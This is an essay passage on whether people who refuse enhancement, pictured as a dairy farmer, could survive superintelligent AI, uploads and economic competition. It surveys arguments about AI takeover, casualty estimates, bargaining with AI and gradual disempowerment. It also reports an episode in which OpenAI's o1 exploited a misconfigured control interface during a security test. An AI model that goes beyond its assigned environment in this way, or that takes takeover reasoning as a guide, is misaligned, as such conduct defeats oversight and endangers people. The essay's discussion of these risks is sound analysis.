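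Later writers revived the idea in a different form. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, another mailing list about the singularity. Humans who do well in some other possible future could run simulations of AIs that believe they have just defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that has really won then cannot be sure that it isn't in such a simulation. It would give up almost nothing by sparing people, and might gain a great deal.

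Both schemes depend on someone being able to check how a superintelligence behaves. In the compact, a species must be able to see how other superintelligences behaved. In the simulation scheme, the simulators must make a fake world good enough to deceive a superintelligence, and the AI must believe that they would bother to do so.

In the archive scenario, which also has a low probability, people do become posthuman, and beyond a certain level of intelligence nothing of the old personality is left. If computing power is unlimited, though, each earlier self can keep running as an active program. Millions of versions of the farmer might alter themselves in strange ways while the version from the first day stayed as she was. Yudkowsky thought this was probably the most enjoyable outcome from a human point of view. It would suit somebody who wants both to change and to stay the same, but the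 farmer wanted no version of herself to change, and the one that stayed the same would depend on the superintelligences who maintained the archive. In a note for novelists, Yudkowsky suggested that the superintelligences might suddenly leave the universe, and that everybody else would then fight for control of a world that was falling apart.

### Restraint on principle

Superintelligences might be wise enough to respect the farmer's wishes, which may be the possibility she would like most. They would live nearby, help anyone who asked, and otherwise keep to themselves. Yudkowsky called this barrier "In silence and quiet" and rated it implausible.

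He objected first that the picture comes from human stories in which a person attains wisdom and retires to a mountain. He understood the appeal, but thought it a failure of imagination to expect the same of a superintelligence. He then argued that there is no stable middle position. If superintelligences have goals that concern humanity, they will remake the world to suit those goals. If they have none, they will ignore people, with much the same effect as if they had left. He could see no third kind of superintelligence that would help when asked and otherwise leave people alone, unless something like the compact required it to.

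The second objection leaves out goals that leaving people alone would satisfy. A woman who cares a great deal about her old meadow may show it by not ploughing it. A superintelligence might likewise value people's ability to run their own lives, which would give it a goal that concerns humanity and a reason not to remake the village. Yudkowsky does show that such restraint can't be taken for granted, and builders who want it may have to put it there deliberately, as he later proposed.

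An AI that cared about people might also change them. In a comment under his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he notes that people who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, or adjust the landscape to their taste. If an AI preserved humanity in the same way, he expects the result to be a facsimile of humanity, and he would count that as the AI having killed us.

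### The cost of sparing the Earth

If a superintelligence stays in the solar system and wants energy, its obvious source is the Sun. It could surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures all the light. The Earth would then freeze unless the superintelligence left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

The amount of sunlight given up through the gap depends on the Earth's size and its distance from the Sun. At a distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and a planet of radius *r* intercepts what falls on a disc of area π*r*², so its share of the light is (*r*/2*d*)². With *r* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, the Earth's share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. That is still some 170,000 trillion watts, about 200,000 times the 800 billion watts needed to keep eight billion human bodies running. Preserving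 the farmer's way of life takes far more power than keeping her alive, because her pasture needs daylight and weather.

Some advocates of rapid AI development argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big* that having plenty of something is not a reason to give a little of it away. He compares leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere, so that sunlight reaches the Earth, to a gift from Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's energy as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he doesn't. An AI that leaves the gap has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it will leave one only if it cares about something on Earth.

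The argument assumes an AI that always has a use for more energy. An AI with modest goals could take a few billion watts and stop. Yudkowsky answers that developers train AIs to solve hard problems, which also trains them not to give up. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, whose developers asked it to break into software as a security test. The software failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the secret it was looking for. This shows persistence in finishing a task, but not that o1 seeks unlimited resources, since it had no reason to continue once it had the secret. Yudkowsky also argues, more theoretically, that even a lazy AI might find that the easiest way to do its work is to build another AI that isn't lazy.

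Readers also objected to the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given around $100 million to charity, a share of his wealth more than a million times larger than the share the Earth needs. Another said that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, not asking for a gift. Yudkowsky had written that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked, but that whether he would depended almost entirely on whether he wanted to. His critics largely agree, but think a superintelligence might want to spare the Earth.

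### Slight concern

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the fullest version of this answer in a comment under Soares's post. He estimated that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. The lower figure suits an AI that expects to control many stars, since the sunlight reaching the Earth is a trillionth of the output of about 450 Suns. He argued that even a very weak preference about humans would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend more than that on preserving the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences will probably also be messy, and humans will have created it and dealt with it from the start. Christiano thought somebody might reasonably put the chance that an AI would care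 a little about humans as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a superintelligence would care about people even a little, though they don't dispute that a little care would be enough. In a question-and-answer session for the Bankless podcast, published as *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky compared an AI that cares a tiny bit to a computer that runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, since somebody still has to write all of Windows 11. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that building a little care would be easier than building a lot, but a weaker one to Christiano, who expects slight care to arise without anybody building it.

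An AI that happens to care slightly about something might care about the wrong thing. It might weakly prefer a beautiful Earth, or one that produces as much as possible, and either preference could be bad for the people living there. It might also care too little about people. One reader imagined an AI that would pay a dollar for a person's survival. That is plenty while food and oxygen are readily available, but not if machines are taking the Earth apart and both have to be manufactured at great expense. Another reader worried that weak or distorted concern could produce lives worse than death, and objected when people raised the possibility of AIs keeping humans alive but left out this risk.

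A superintelligence might lose more than sunlight by delaying. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that aims to reach as many as possible has reason to start early. Soares suggests that it might burn the Earth's plants and animals as fuel to start sooner. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, which is negligible over cosmic time. But he also thought that pollution from very rapid industrial growth was more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere was, which would put the farmer in a position like that of the anaerobic bacteria.

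A month's delay would matter much more to an AI with rivals, because one that paused to protect the climate could lose nearly everything to one that did not. Christiano considered such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after AIs had taken control. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill large fractions of humanity but considers extinction unlikely. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because he thinks people would fight back. These are all judgements about an event that has never happened, and Greenblatt warns that his notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative.

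### Trade

People might also survive by being useful. In the 1998 colloquium, Anders Sandberg appealed to the law of comparative advantage, by which an advanced group can gain from trading with a less advanced one even if it is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 10 hours to make 15 buns. If each country wants 30 of each and works alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and 15 of the hot dogs while Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

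The law of comparative advantage shows that trading with another country is better than working alone, but not that it is better than taking that country's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay, and many were slaughtered. Similarly, a farmer's milk might be worth something to a superintelligence, but less than what the superintelligence could make with the sunlight that falls on her pasture. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

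The stronger arguments from trade don't rely on human labour. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that a superintelligence might spare its makers to signal its reliability to others it may meet later. They would trust it less if it had destroyed its creators, and keeping them alive would take few resources. Another reader replied that superintelligences would see humans as something like rocks, so destroying them wouldn't harm its reputation. Soares accepts it as plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses a list of such practical reasons to an unfriendly AI, in the hope that one will read it.

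Bargaining looks more promising before an AI is powerful enough to ignore people. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI able to attempt a takeover, but not sure of succeeding, might cooperate if offered terms. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* gives the usual reason from social science, that war leaves both sides worse off than a compromise would. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* maintains that powerful agents with different goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, but that claim concerns agents who are each powerful. An agreement made while the AI was unsure of winning would protect the farmer afterwards only if the AI still had a reason to keep it once it could win without effort.

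Even an AI willing to leave people the sunlight they need would have to deal with those who could build another AI. Soares argues that people who have just made one superintelligence might make a second, which could threaten the first, and that killing everyone would be easier than watching them for ever. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that watching them would be easy. He estimated that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what human bodies already use. If he is right, the AI could let humanity live without giving up much, but it would not be leaving people alone. A farmer with no wish to build a superintelligence might never notice her guards, though her son might if he took up computer science.

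## Slow spread, economic competition and the cost of refusing

If the change spreads slowly, it might begin in a few cities, run into trouble there and take decades to reach the farmer's valley. She may never meet a superintelligence that has to decide whether to spare her. Several of the 1998 commentators expected something like this. Whether a slow spread would help her depends on how fast those who change first are advancing, and on whether she can still earn a living once they are far ahead.

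### Friction

Benford based his forecast that most of humanity "won't take part" on an analogy from physics. He wrote that a "simple resistive term" is enough to make any singularity non-singular. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, for example, becomes infinite after one unit of time. But if a little drag reduces the growth rate by a thousandth of the quantity's cube, the quantity levels off at 1,000. Benford expected glitches and failures of power or support to act as drag on any group trying to pull away from everyone else.

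In this example, the drag prevents an infinite increase but still allows a thousandfold one. Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing in his singularity becomes infinite, and his argument doesn't depend on it. Nielsen added that a superintelligence might get around the obstacles and that any interruption might be temporary. He asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once it ended. Such glitches would give the farmer more time, but they don't explain why most people would stay out permanently.

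Max More argued that even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, it would change the world gradually, because it would need money and people's cooperation and would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. He gave the example of office computers. Businesses had used them for decades but had begun to see clear productivity gains only in the last few years, as they reorganised their work around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence.

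The office computer is weak evidence about how quickly a machine that could run a business itself would spread. Office computers are useful only once staff learn to use them, whereas a superintelligence could set up a new firm and compete with existing ones. Vinge expected new technologies to be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. He called this an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure.

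More thought the most likely route was a closer integration of humans and machines, which could quickly become widespread, and he imagined billions of augmented humans. On his forecast, the farmer would have more years to decide than Yudkowsky allowed her, but during those years she would belong to a shrinking minority.

### How far behind is too far

Anders Sandberg asked whether new technology would spread faster than it grew. If it doesn't, he reasoned, differences between groups will grow exponentially along with everything else. If the leaders' capacity doubles every *T* years and other people are *L* years behind, the leaders have 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much capacity.

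| Leaders' capacity doubles every | Their lead over people five years behind | Delay that keeps the lead at 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 times | 5 years |
| 1 year | 32 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | about 1 million times | 6½ weeks |

Sandberg saw several reasons for the delay to shrink. Researchers publish their results, firms want customers, and each new technology seemed to be spreading faster than the last. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone a *yuppie-nalle* (yuppie's teddy bear), but by 1998 a sizeable share of them owned one. He also noted that factories need time to retool and test, and people need time to learn, which holds everybody back. A delay that comes from human learning won't shrink just because the leaders speed up, so a five-year delay that was a minor handicap in one century can become a hopeless one in the next, when more changes in those five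 years.

The table describes people who follow the leaders at a distance. The farmer doesn't follow them, so she falls a year further behind every year. After twenty years, the leaders would have four times her capacity if theirs doubled every decade, and about a million times if it doubled every year. Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, thought a singularity might be largely a matter of perspective, since progress is most bewildering to someone who stands still. His examples were hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society and, as the extreme case, a chimp that stands still while Cro-Magnon humans drive it extinct. He thought the rest of humanity could advance along with the people at the front, but that possibility doesn't help people who refuse to.

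Being far behind does not in itself hurt anyone. A neighbour with a million times the farmer's capacity might still be friendly to her. The danger is that the leaders could use their advantage to control everybody else. Sandberg called a technology dominant if it gave its first owner practically unlimited power over all others. It would have to be impossible to stop with other technologies or with simple measures such as hiding. The owner would have to be able to detect attempts to develop a rival, and be far enough ahead to prevent them. The owner would also have to be clearly willing to use the technology, even if desperate people might strike back irrationally.

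Nuclear weapons failed this test, because the United States could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would probably fail it too, since competing groups and early prototypes would exist before anyone had a finished version. He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field at once, because it would lack the specialists. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

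Rivals protect the farmer only if their capacity is close to the leaders', and being only a short time behind does not guarantee that. If the leaders' capacity doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of it. If it doubles every week, six months is 26 doublings, and the leaders have about 67 million times the rival's capacity. Being small is also much less of a handicap for a group whose AI can do the specialists' work. Sandberg's conditions are therefore hard to meet in a slow transition, but would be much easier in the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky expected.

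### Plans for going first together

Anyone who accepts this arithmetic has reason to want to be among the leaders and to fear whoever gets there earlier. In March 1999 den Otter, a regular on the Extropians list, wrote that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he himself could transcend. Michael Lorrey answered that if people guard against even one person getting there before them, nobody will ever upload, because somebody has to test the technology. He expected those who could afford it to follow the testers, and their effect on the economy to help others follow.

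In July den Otter proposed a project that would concentrate on developing uploading and then upload everyone involved at the same moment, so that nobody would be first. Billy Brown, who quoted the plan the same day, thought uploading was much harder than its supporters realised and recommended neural interfaces and brain enhancements instead. Den Otter mainly objected to Yudkowsky's plan to build a seed AI and hope that it would be kind, which he called suicidally reckless. Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to stop the singularity.

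Yudkowsky objected that keeping everybody in step would mean holding back dangerous technologies for decades. He expected nanotechnology by 2015, transhuman AI by 2020 and the first uploads by 2040, with uploading available to the average person by 2060. Until then, den Otter would have to spend 45 years preventing a nanotechnology war, 40 stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI, and 20 stopping dictators from uploading themselves. The first two forecasts did not come true, but the objection still holds as long as the dangerous technologies arrive well before uploading becomes cheap.

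Den Otter answered that he needed only 25 years without such a war and 20 without an AI, because he didn't intend to wait for the average person. He said synchronised uploading was feasible for a limited number of people, some of whom might choose to raise the rest later. His plan now depended on a few people getting ahead of everyone else, which it was originally meant to guard against. He argued that anyone serious about survival had to be in the first wave, and he advised his readers to get rich.

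Den Otter did offer an argument on behalf of those left outside, which Yudkowsky quoted in a long reply. He argued that if uploads keep the main parts of their personalities, the altruists among them will protect ordinary humans, and the others will probably compromise rather than risk a lethal fight over it. If uploads change beyond recognition, he argued, humanity is no worse off than it would be with an AI. He put the chance of survival at probably better than 10% for everybody, and at up to 50% for members of the project. In a later post he repeated that several superintelligences created at once would be more likely to compromise than fight.

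His own view of superintelligence undermines the first half of that argument. He had told Yudkowsky that a sensible superintelligence would shed altruism as a leftover from evolution and regard people as microbes that might produce competitors. If so, the altruists in the project would lose their altruism too, and the farmer would have no protectors. Yudkowsky made a similar point and thought the uploads would probably change beyond recognition. He added that the plan needed so many things to go right that a nuclear war or a nanotechnological disaster could easily come first. A project that made everybody wait would also lose to a reckless researcher who went ahead without delay.

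Cheating is the other weakness. Den Otter said that a group of almost any size could take part, given a security system to stop anyone from "ascending on the sly". But if only one member in a thousand would cheat, a group of 6,000 contains about six cheats. If an upload can double its capacity every hour, a one-day head start multiplies that capacity by about 17 million. Yudkowsky pointed out that a cheat could gain enough of an advantage without upgrading, by running for a few million years of subjective time before the others started.

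By December, Yudkowsky was offering to start the machines himself and walk away. He also suggested that den Otter's group could upload him without upgrading him, so that he could judge whether the others were advancing together, or that he could write an AI to judge this instead. Den Otter liked the idea of a specialised AI, but said Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in its source code, so the group would still have to trust him. An AI able to catch a superintelligent cheat would also have to be extremely capable, and den Otter had proposed his plan to avoid relying on such a machine.

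Yudkowsky had already considered a version for the whole of humanity, as one of his zone barriers, in which everybody upgrades at the same time and the first seed AI takes at least a thousand years of subjective time to build. He thought people might deliberately arrange to upgrade this way, but that cheaters would break the arrangement. If the farmer refuses to upgrade, the others can wait for her, which gives her a veto, or they can upgrade her against her will. They can also go on without her, but then the upgrading is no longer simultaneous.

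The Pause, another of Yudkowsky's barriers, would suit the farmer better. In this scenario, somebody develops advanced nanotechnology so far ahead of everyone else that they control the material world. They confiscate all other advanced technology and declare a thousand-year holiday in which nobody becomes superintelligent or ages. Yudkowsky thought this would be fun but doubted that programming nanotechnology would be easy enough to give anyone such power. The rulers would also have to meet all of Sandberg's conditions for a dominant technology for the whole thousand years. The farmer could keep her cows, but she would stop ageing without having chosen to.

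### How wages could fall while wealth rises

If none of these plans works, and the people who go ahead leave the farmer and her neighbours alone, those who refuse still have to pay for food, fuel and housing. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what might happen to their income if uploading became possible before anyone could write a human-level AI.

The economic effects come mainly from copying. A human worker takes twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of a trained upload can start work as soon as somebody has paid for its hardware. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who becomes an upload. An investor offers to lend her the money for a copy, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living even after repaying the loan. She keeps agreeing until pay for contract law falls to the lowest income at which she would make another. A few such uploads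 would be enough to lower wages across the profession, and a large fraction of contract lawyers might then be copies of one person.

Total wealth could rise even as pay per worker falls. To take invented figures, suppose a million human lawyers earn $100,000 each, and one upload would accept $6,000 a year, including the repayments on her hardware. If she makes copies until there are 100 million of her and pay has fallen to $6,000, total wages in the profession rise from $100 billion to $600 billion, but a human lawyer can no longer live on that pay.

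Hanson thought people who did not upload could still do well if they owned a share of the new economy. If they held shares in firms that lent money to uploads, and uploads spent much of their earnings repaying those loans, these investors would gain more from their shares than they lost in wages. They could then stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to prepare by spreading their savings across mutual funds, real estate and other assets, and if possible by selling fractions of their future wages. Janitors would have longer to prepare than programmers, because the first uploads would lack good bodies.

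He recognised that some people would own too little. If voters demanded action, he wanted politicians to tax uploads and their copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. He preferred this to a ban, which would give up the extra wealth and probably only move the transition to another country. In a footnote he conceded that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also opposed delay, because it might leave latecomers to the transition further behind. Computers would go on getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few dozen uploads could copy themselves by the billion and fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance.

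In a published debate with James Hughes, Hanson complained that Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* had severely misrepresented his essay by portraying him as a gleeful advocate of a pampered ruling class set apart from downtrodden masses. The essay describes such a division without celebrating it. *RacingTowardTheSpike excerpt* quotes Hanson's view that the typical upload copy would earn close to "subsistence", while somebody who limited their copying might turn a nest egg into fabulous wealth. On this account, people who own capital do well and people who live by working do badly, whether or not they have uploaded, so a woman who refused to upload would still be comfortable if she owned shares.

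### A household without wages

Suppose a couple in the farmer's village rent a cottage and work at the local dairy. Together they earn $50,000 a year and have $300,000 in a diversified fund (all figures here are illustrative). Machines take over the dairy work, and the couple's wages fall to zero. They cut their spending to $24,000 a year, nearly all of it on rent and food, and withdraw that amount from the fund at the end of each year.

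In the first year they spend 8% of their savings. The money will last for ever if the fund's return exceeds the yearly rise in their costs by at least eight percentage points. Suppose the economy is growing very fast and the fund returns 30% a year.

| Yearly rise in rent and food prices | How long the savings last |
|---|---|
| 20% | For ever |
| 30% | 16 years |
| 50% | 8 years |

A 30% return is very high by today's standards, but it would support this couple only if rent and food prices rose more slowly. If they had $50,000 in savings instead of $300,000, their returns would have to exceed the rise in prices by 48 percentage points.

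Hanson argued that if faster uploads can also increase their wealth faster, market interest rates should rise with their speed, which gives some reason to expect high returns. The prices of land and food are harder to predict. Uploads do not eat, and Hanson calculated that billions of them could live and work in a single high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. Their small need for land and food would help the couple, and so would machines if they made food very cheap.

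Generating the power could take land, though. Hanson estimated that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall could run on 16 watts and think about 260 times faster than a human. If the farmer's thirty cows graze 15 hectares, and solar panels there would average 30 watts per square metre over the year, her pasture could power about 280,000 such uploads. If each paid only $10 a year to use the land, the rent would be $2.8 million. The farmer's landlord would find that hard to turn down. If people can get power more cheaply from reactors or from space, most of this pressure disappears, and the couple's rent may hardly rise.

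The farmer is better placed than the couple if she owns her fields outright. She has milk and somewhere to live, and higher land prices make her richer. But a local tax of 1% on the value of land would rise with those prices, and she has to pay it in money. If nobody buys her milk any more, she can pay the tax by selling a hundredth of her remaining land each year, which would leave her with half of it after 69 years. She would have to sell more to buy diesel and medicine. She would be able to keep refusing for her lifetime, but her grandchildren might inherit very little land.

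Hanson told readers who didn't want to be highly copied uploads to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Their descendants would own more each generation but account for a declining share of the world's wealth and population. A family can live well on a tiny share of an enormous economy, as long as others keep respecting its property.

### Competition without an attack

The farmer's property could lose its protection without anyone attacking her. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. In their account, that dependence weakens as AI takes over these roles, and people could gradually lose their influence without any machine seizing power. A government that gets nearly all its revenue from taxes on machines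 has less reason to care what happens to a village of 400.

This is a serious problem for Hanson's proposal to tax uploads, since somebody has to want to collect the tax and hand it to people who contribute nothing. But pensioners do not work and still have considerable power over governments, because they vote. If AI systems reliably carried out the wishes of voters and shareholders, people might keep control without being needed. The disagreement is largely about whether the machines would keep carrying out people's wishes, and whether human institutions would keep responding to people, once they could be ignored without consequences. Vinge touched on the same problem in 1998, when he listed lasting technological unemployment among the signs of an approaching singularity and said that arguments about economic return would have to consider "just who (or what)" was getting it.

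Competition may also favour minds that care about very little. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, which he announced on the SL4 mailing list in 2004, describes how some seemingly upward paths of evolution could end in dystopia. The discussion that followed on the list contrasted minds that value things like humour, love, dancing and friendship with minds that have given them up to work more efficiently. If the efficient minds reproduce faster and acquire more resources, they could come to make up nearly the whole population. Hanson had expected uploads to evolve in a similar way, with values that cut out any consumption that did not contribute to their long-term productivity.

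Michael Wilson replied on the list that this competition could continue even under a Sysop, a superintelligence that stops people from harming one another. He said it would end only if somebody kept the different kinds of mind apart, for example through a primitive division between uploads and flesh-and-blood people. A rule against harm would stop anyone from stealing the farmer's pasture, but people could still choose not to buy her milk, and a higher bidder could still rent the field that the couple's cottage stands on.

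### The opt-out problem

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an "opt-out problem" in which some people turn down the benefits of AI and fall further and further behind. He worried particularly about a vicious circle in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technology that would help them decide better, until they form an underclass. He did not think it right to force them to use it, but hoped that better public understanding of science would help. He also noted that most people do end up adopting technologies they can choose individually.

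Better information is a sensible remedy for people who refuse because they were misinformed, but it doesn't help the farmer, who understands what she is turning down and objects to what she would lose by accepting it. Her problem is that other people's choices keep making it harder for her to refuse. As mobile phones spread, telephone companies removed public call boxes, and people who had never wanted a mobile lost a service they used. Amodei's observation that most people adopt such things in the end may partly reflect this pressure, so it is poor evidence that they were glad to.

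Figures on how many people use AI do not measure how many it affects. A dairy farmer may never use it, while the company that buys her milk uses it to set the price and her bank uses it to decide on her loan. A survey would count her as a non-user, but she is no more insulated from AI than a neighbour who uses it every day.

Refusing could also isolate people socially. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent forecaster of the singularity, predicted that by the end of the 21st century people without neural implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with people who had them. If Kurzweil is right, the farmer could have a good income from shares and still be unable to follow what her son was saying, and people who refuse implants will increasingly want one another's company.

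Hanson thought uploads were unlikely to seize everyone else's property as long as they lived and worked among ordinary people. By his analogy, short people could in principle kill all the tall people, but some of their friends are tall, and they know that another group might be next. He wrote that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, so he advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas, and against treating them as property. His reasoning applies equally to humans who withdraw from uploads. A community that cuts itself off may keep its way of life for longer, but it will have fewer friends outside if somebody wants its land.

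## Communities that live apart

The farmer and her neighbours might still want a boundary, even if they lost friends outside it. Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) suggested that the ideal social order may let people form independent societies "voluntarily secluded from the rest of the world", whether to keep up traditional ways of life or to try new kinds of communal living. Close to a hundred people contributed to the text, which aimed at a broad consensus, according to a later version, Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* This suggests that the transhumanist movement, which advocates enhancement, was willing to accommodate people who did not want it.

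Bostrom wanted to balance the autonomy of a society that lives apart against the security of people outside it and the protection of vulnerable or oppressed people inside it. He called this a delicate task and a familiar problem in political philosophy, and he didn't try to solve it.

Both limits require outsiders to be able to inspect the community. The freedom that lets four hundred villagers keep cows would also let four hundred engineers secretly build a weapon or a superintelligence, and nobody can tell the two settlements apart without inspecting both. A villager whose elders beat her or forbid her to leave needs someone outside to learn of it and intervene. So even if the world adopted Bostrom's proposal in full, the farmer would live apart on terms that more powerful people set and enforced.

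### Room for the old ways

Bostrom did not say where the secluded societies would be. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) proposed using nanotechnology to make new land from the resources of the solar system. He calculated that this could create a million times the Earth's land area, where groups could form almost any society they wished. He wanted everyone to receive a significant share of the unclaimed resources of space. He relied on "active shields", defensive systems with built-in limits on their use for attack, to keep the peace.

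Drexler thought that one test of the freedom a technology offers is whether people can use it to return to primitive ways of life. Modern industry fails the test, because a tractor needs a refinery, a parts factory and many people to run them. He thought molecular machinery would pass, because it could copy itself. Villagers have used yeast, seeds and goats since ancient times without understanding them at the molecular level. In the same way, they could raise new kinds of "plants" and "animals" that supplied medicine or shelter, and otherwise live a stone-age life, or they could keep to the ordinary kinds. The new kinds would free the farmer from buying diesel and medicine in the town, and such purchases are one of the main ways a posthuman economy would reach her. She would instead depend on organisms that she had not designed and could not inspect.

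A population that kept growing exponentially would eventually outgrow even a million Earths. Humanity+ points out that nothing can expand faster than light, so the resources within reach grow at most with the cube of time. A population that had filled the Earth and kept doubling every twenty years would fill a million Earths in about 400 years, after twenty doublings. Rich populations today tend to stop growing, but the Foresight Institute's *limits and downsides*, a chapter on the drawbacks of nanotechnology, doubts that wealth and space will end population growth, because large families become a tradition and behaviour changes more slowly than conditions. Communities that live apart to keep their customs seem especially likely to keep a tradition of large families.

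In his chapter on these societies, Drexler doesn't reserve any part of the Earth for them. The farmer might get a better valley in space, but it wouldn't be the one she lives in. Moravec would let her stay and require those who change to leave Earth.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes a future in which people on Earth live off taxes on fully automated companies and divide into increasingly varied tribes. Some tribes choose a comfortable imitation of an earlier period, "as the Amish today". Everyone is allowed to improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. A person who wants to go further must give up legal standing as a human being, which includes police protection, the subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, she gets complete freedom in space and enough money to set up a comfortable home there. Moravec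 thought voters might let her leave one copy of herself on Earth, altered so that it preferred to stay.

Moravec's scheme would protect much of what the farmer cares about. It might even bar companies from the Moon if they would change its appearance. But living apart would not fully shield her from change. Her neighbours could still become much stronger and cleverer than she is, within the scheme's limits. The companies would compete for customers by building ever better models of human psychology, and Moravec expected them to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

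He called those who left "Exes", and they are the larger threat to the plan. No law would bind them, and he expected them to develop faster than the Earth's "tame economy". He suggested building a duty to defend the Earth into the companies that remained under human law, but these companies would grow under taxes and regulations that the Exes had escaped. If both sides started with equal capacity, and the defenders' capacity doubled every ten years while the Exes' doubled every five, the Exes would have 32 times the defenders' capacity after fifty years and about a thousand times after a century.

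Moravec gave some reasons for hope. Beings who live very long and forget nothing would gain from a reputation for decency, and space offers plenty of room to grow. But in a 1995 *Wired* article, included in a collection of predictions at Elon University, he imagined a company going out of business and leaving its research division in space, unsupervised, to become "superintelligent wildlife". The article describes this as a big problem for the Earth's retired humans, with machines plundering all the local materials.

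Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* reprints a passage in which Moravec describes an expanding region of pure computation that absorbs whatever it meets and recreates it inside. People absorbed this way might go on living as before, unaware that they had become simulations. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his book *Robot*, Moravec suggested that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. He wrote in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* that the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences beyond human constraints. He described the Earth reserved for humans as a retirement for the human race, and he doesn't seem to have expected it to last indefinitely.

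### Why the tall do not kill the short

People who live beside stronger beings need some reason to think those beings will not attack them. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi argued that posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might strike first. The three wanted the law to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity.

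*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes them and repeats Bostrom's answer from the FAQ. He argues that some group may always decide that another is fit for slaughter, and that societies have built laws and institutions with powers of enforcement to prevent this. These institutions don't depend on everyone having equal capacities, since modern societies already include people who differ greatly in strength, health and intellect. For example, the tallest 90 percent of the population could join together and kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't.

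As in Hanson's similar analogy, if the tall massacred the shortest tenth of the population, many would lose short friends, and they know that they might be next. Another tenth would then be the shortest, and if the survivors repeated the massacre six more times, more than half of the original population would be dead. Short people could also fight back with guns or attack the tall while they sleep.

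Each of these restraints weakens as the gap in power grows. The strongest posthumans would never expect to be among the weakest, and they would have nothing to fear from a villager with a shotgun. Weaker posthumans might still worry about being next, but only if they thought the same rule protected both them and the villager.

Bostrom expected people to be enhanced to many degrees, overlapping with the unenhanced, rather than to split into two species. This overlap would make it hard for anyone to say who the enemy was. But a village that refuses every change and keeps everyone else out creates the sharp division he hoped would never form.

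Part of his argument holds even when the gap in power is very large. Newborn babies have no power, but the law protects them because adults enforce it on their behalf. A victim's protection depends more on whether the enforcers are able and willing to stop the attacker than on how the victim compares with either. If there were many posthumans and none could overpower the rest, their police could protect the farmer from a posthuman thief as easily as human police protect a child from a burglar.

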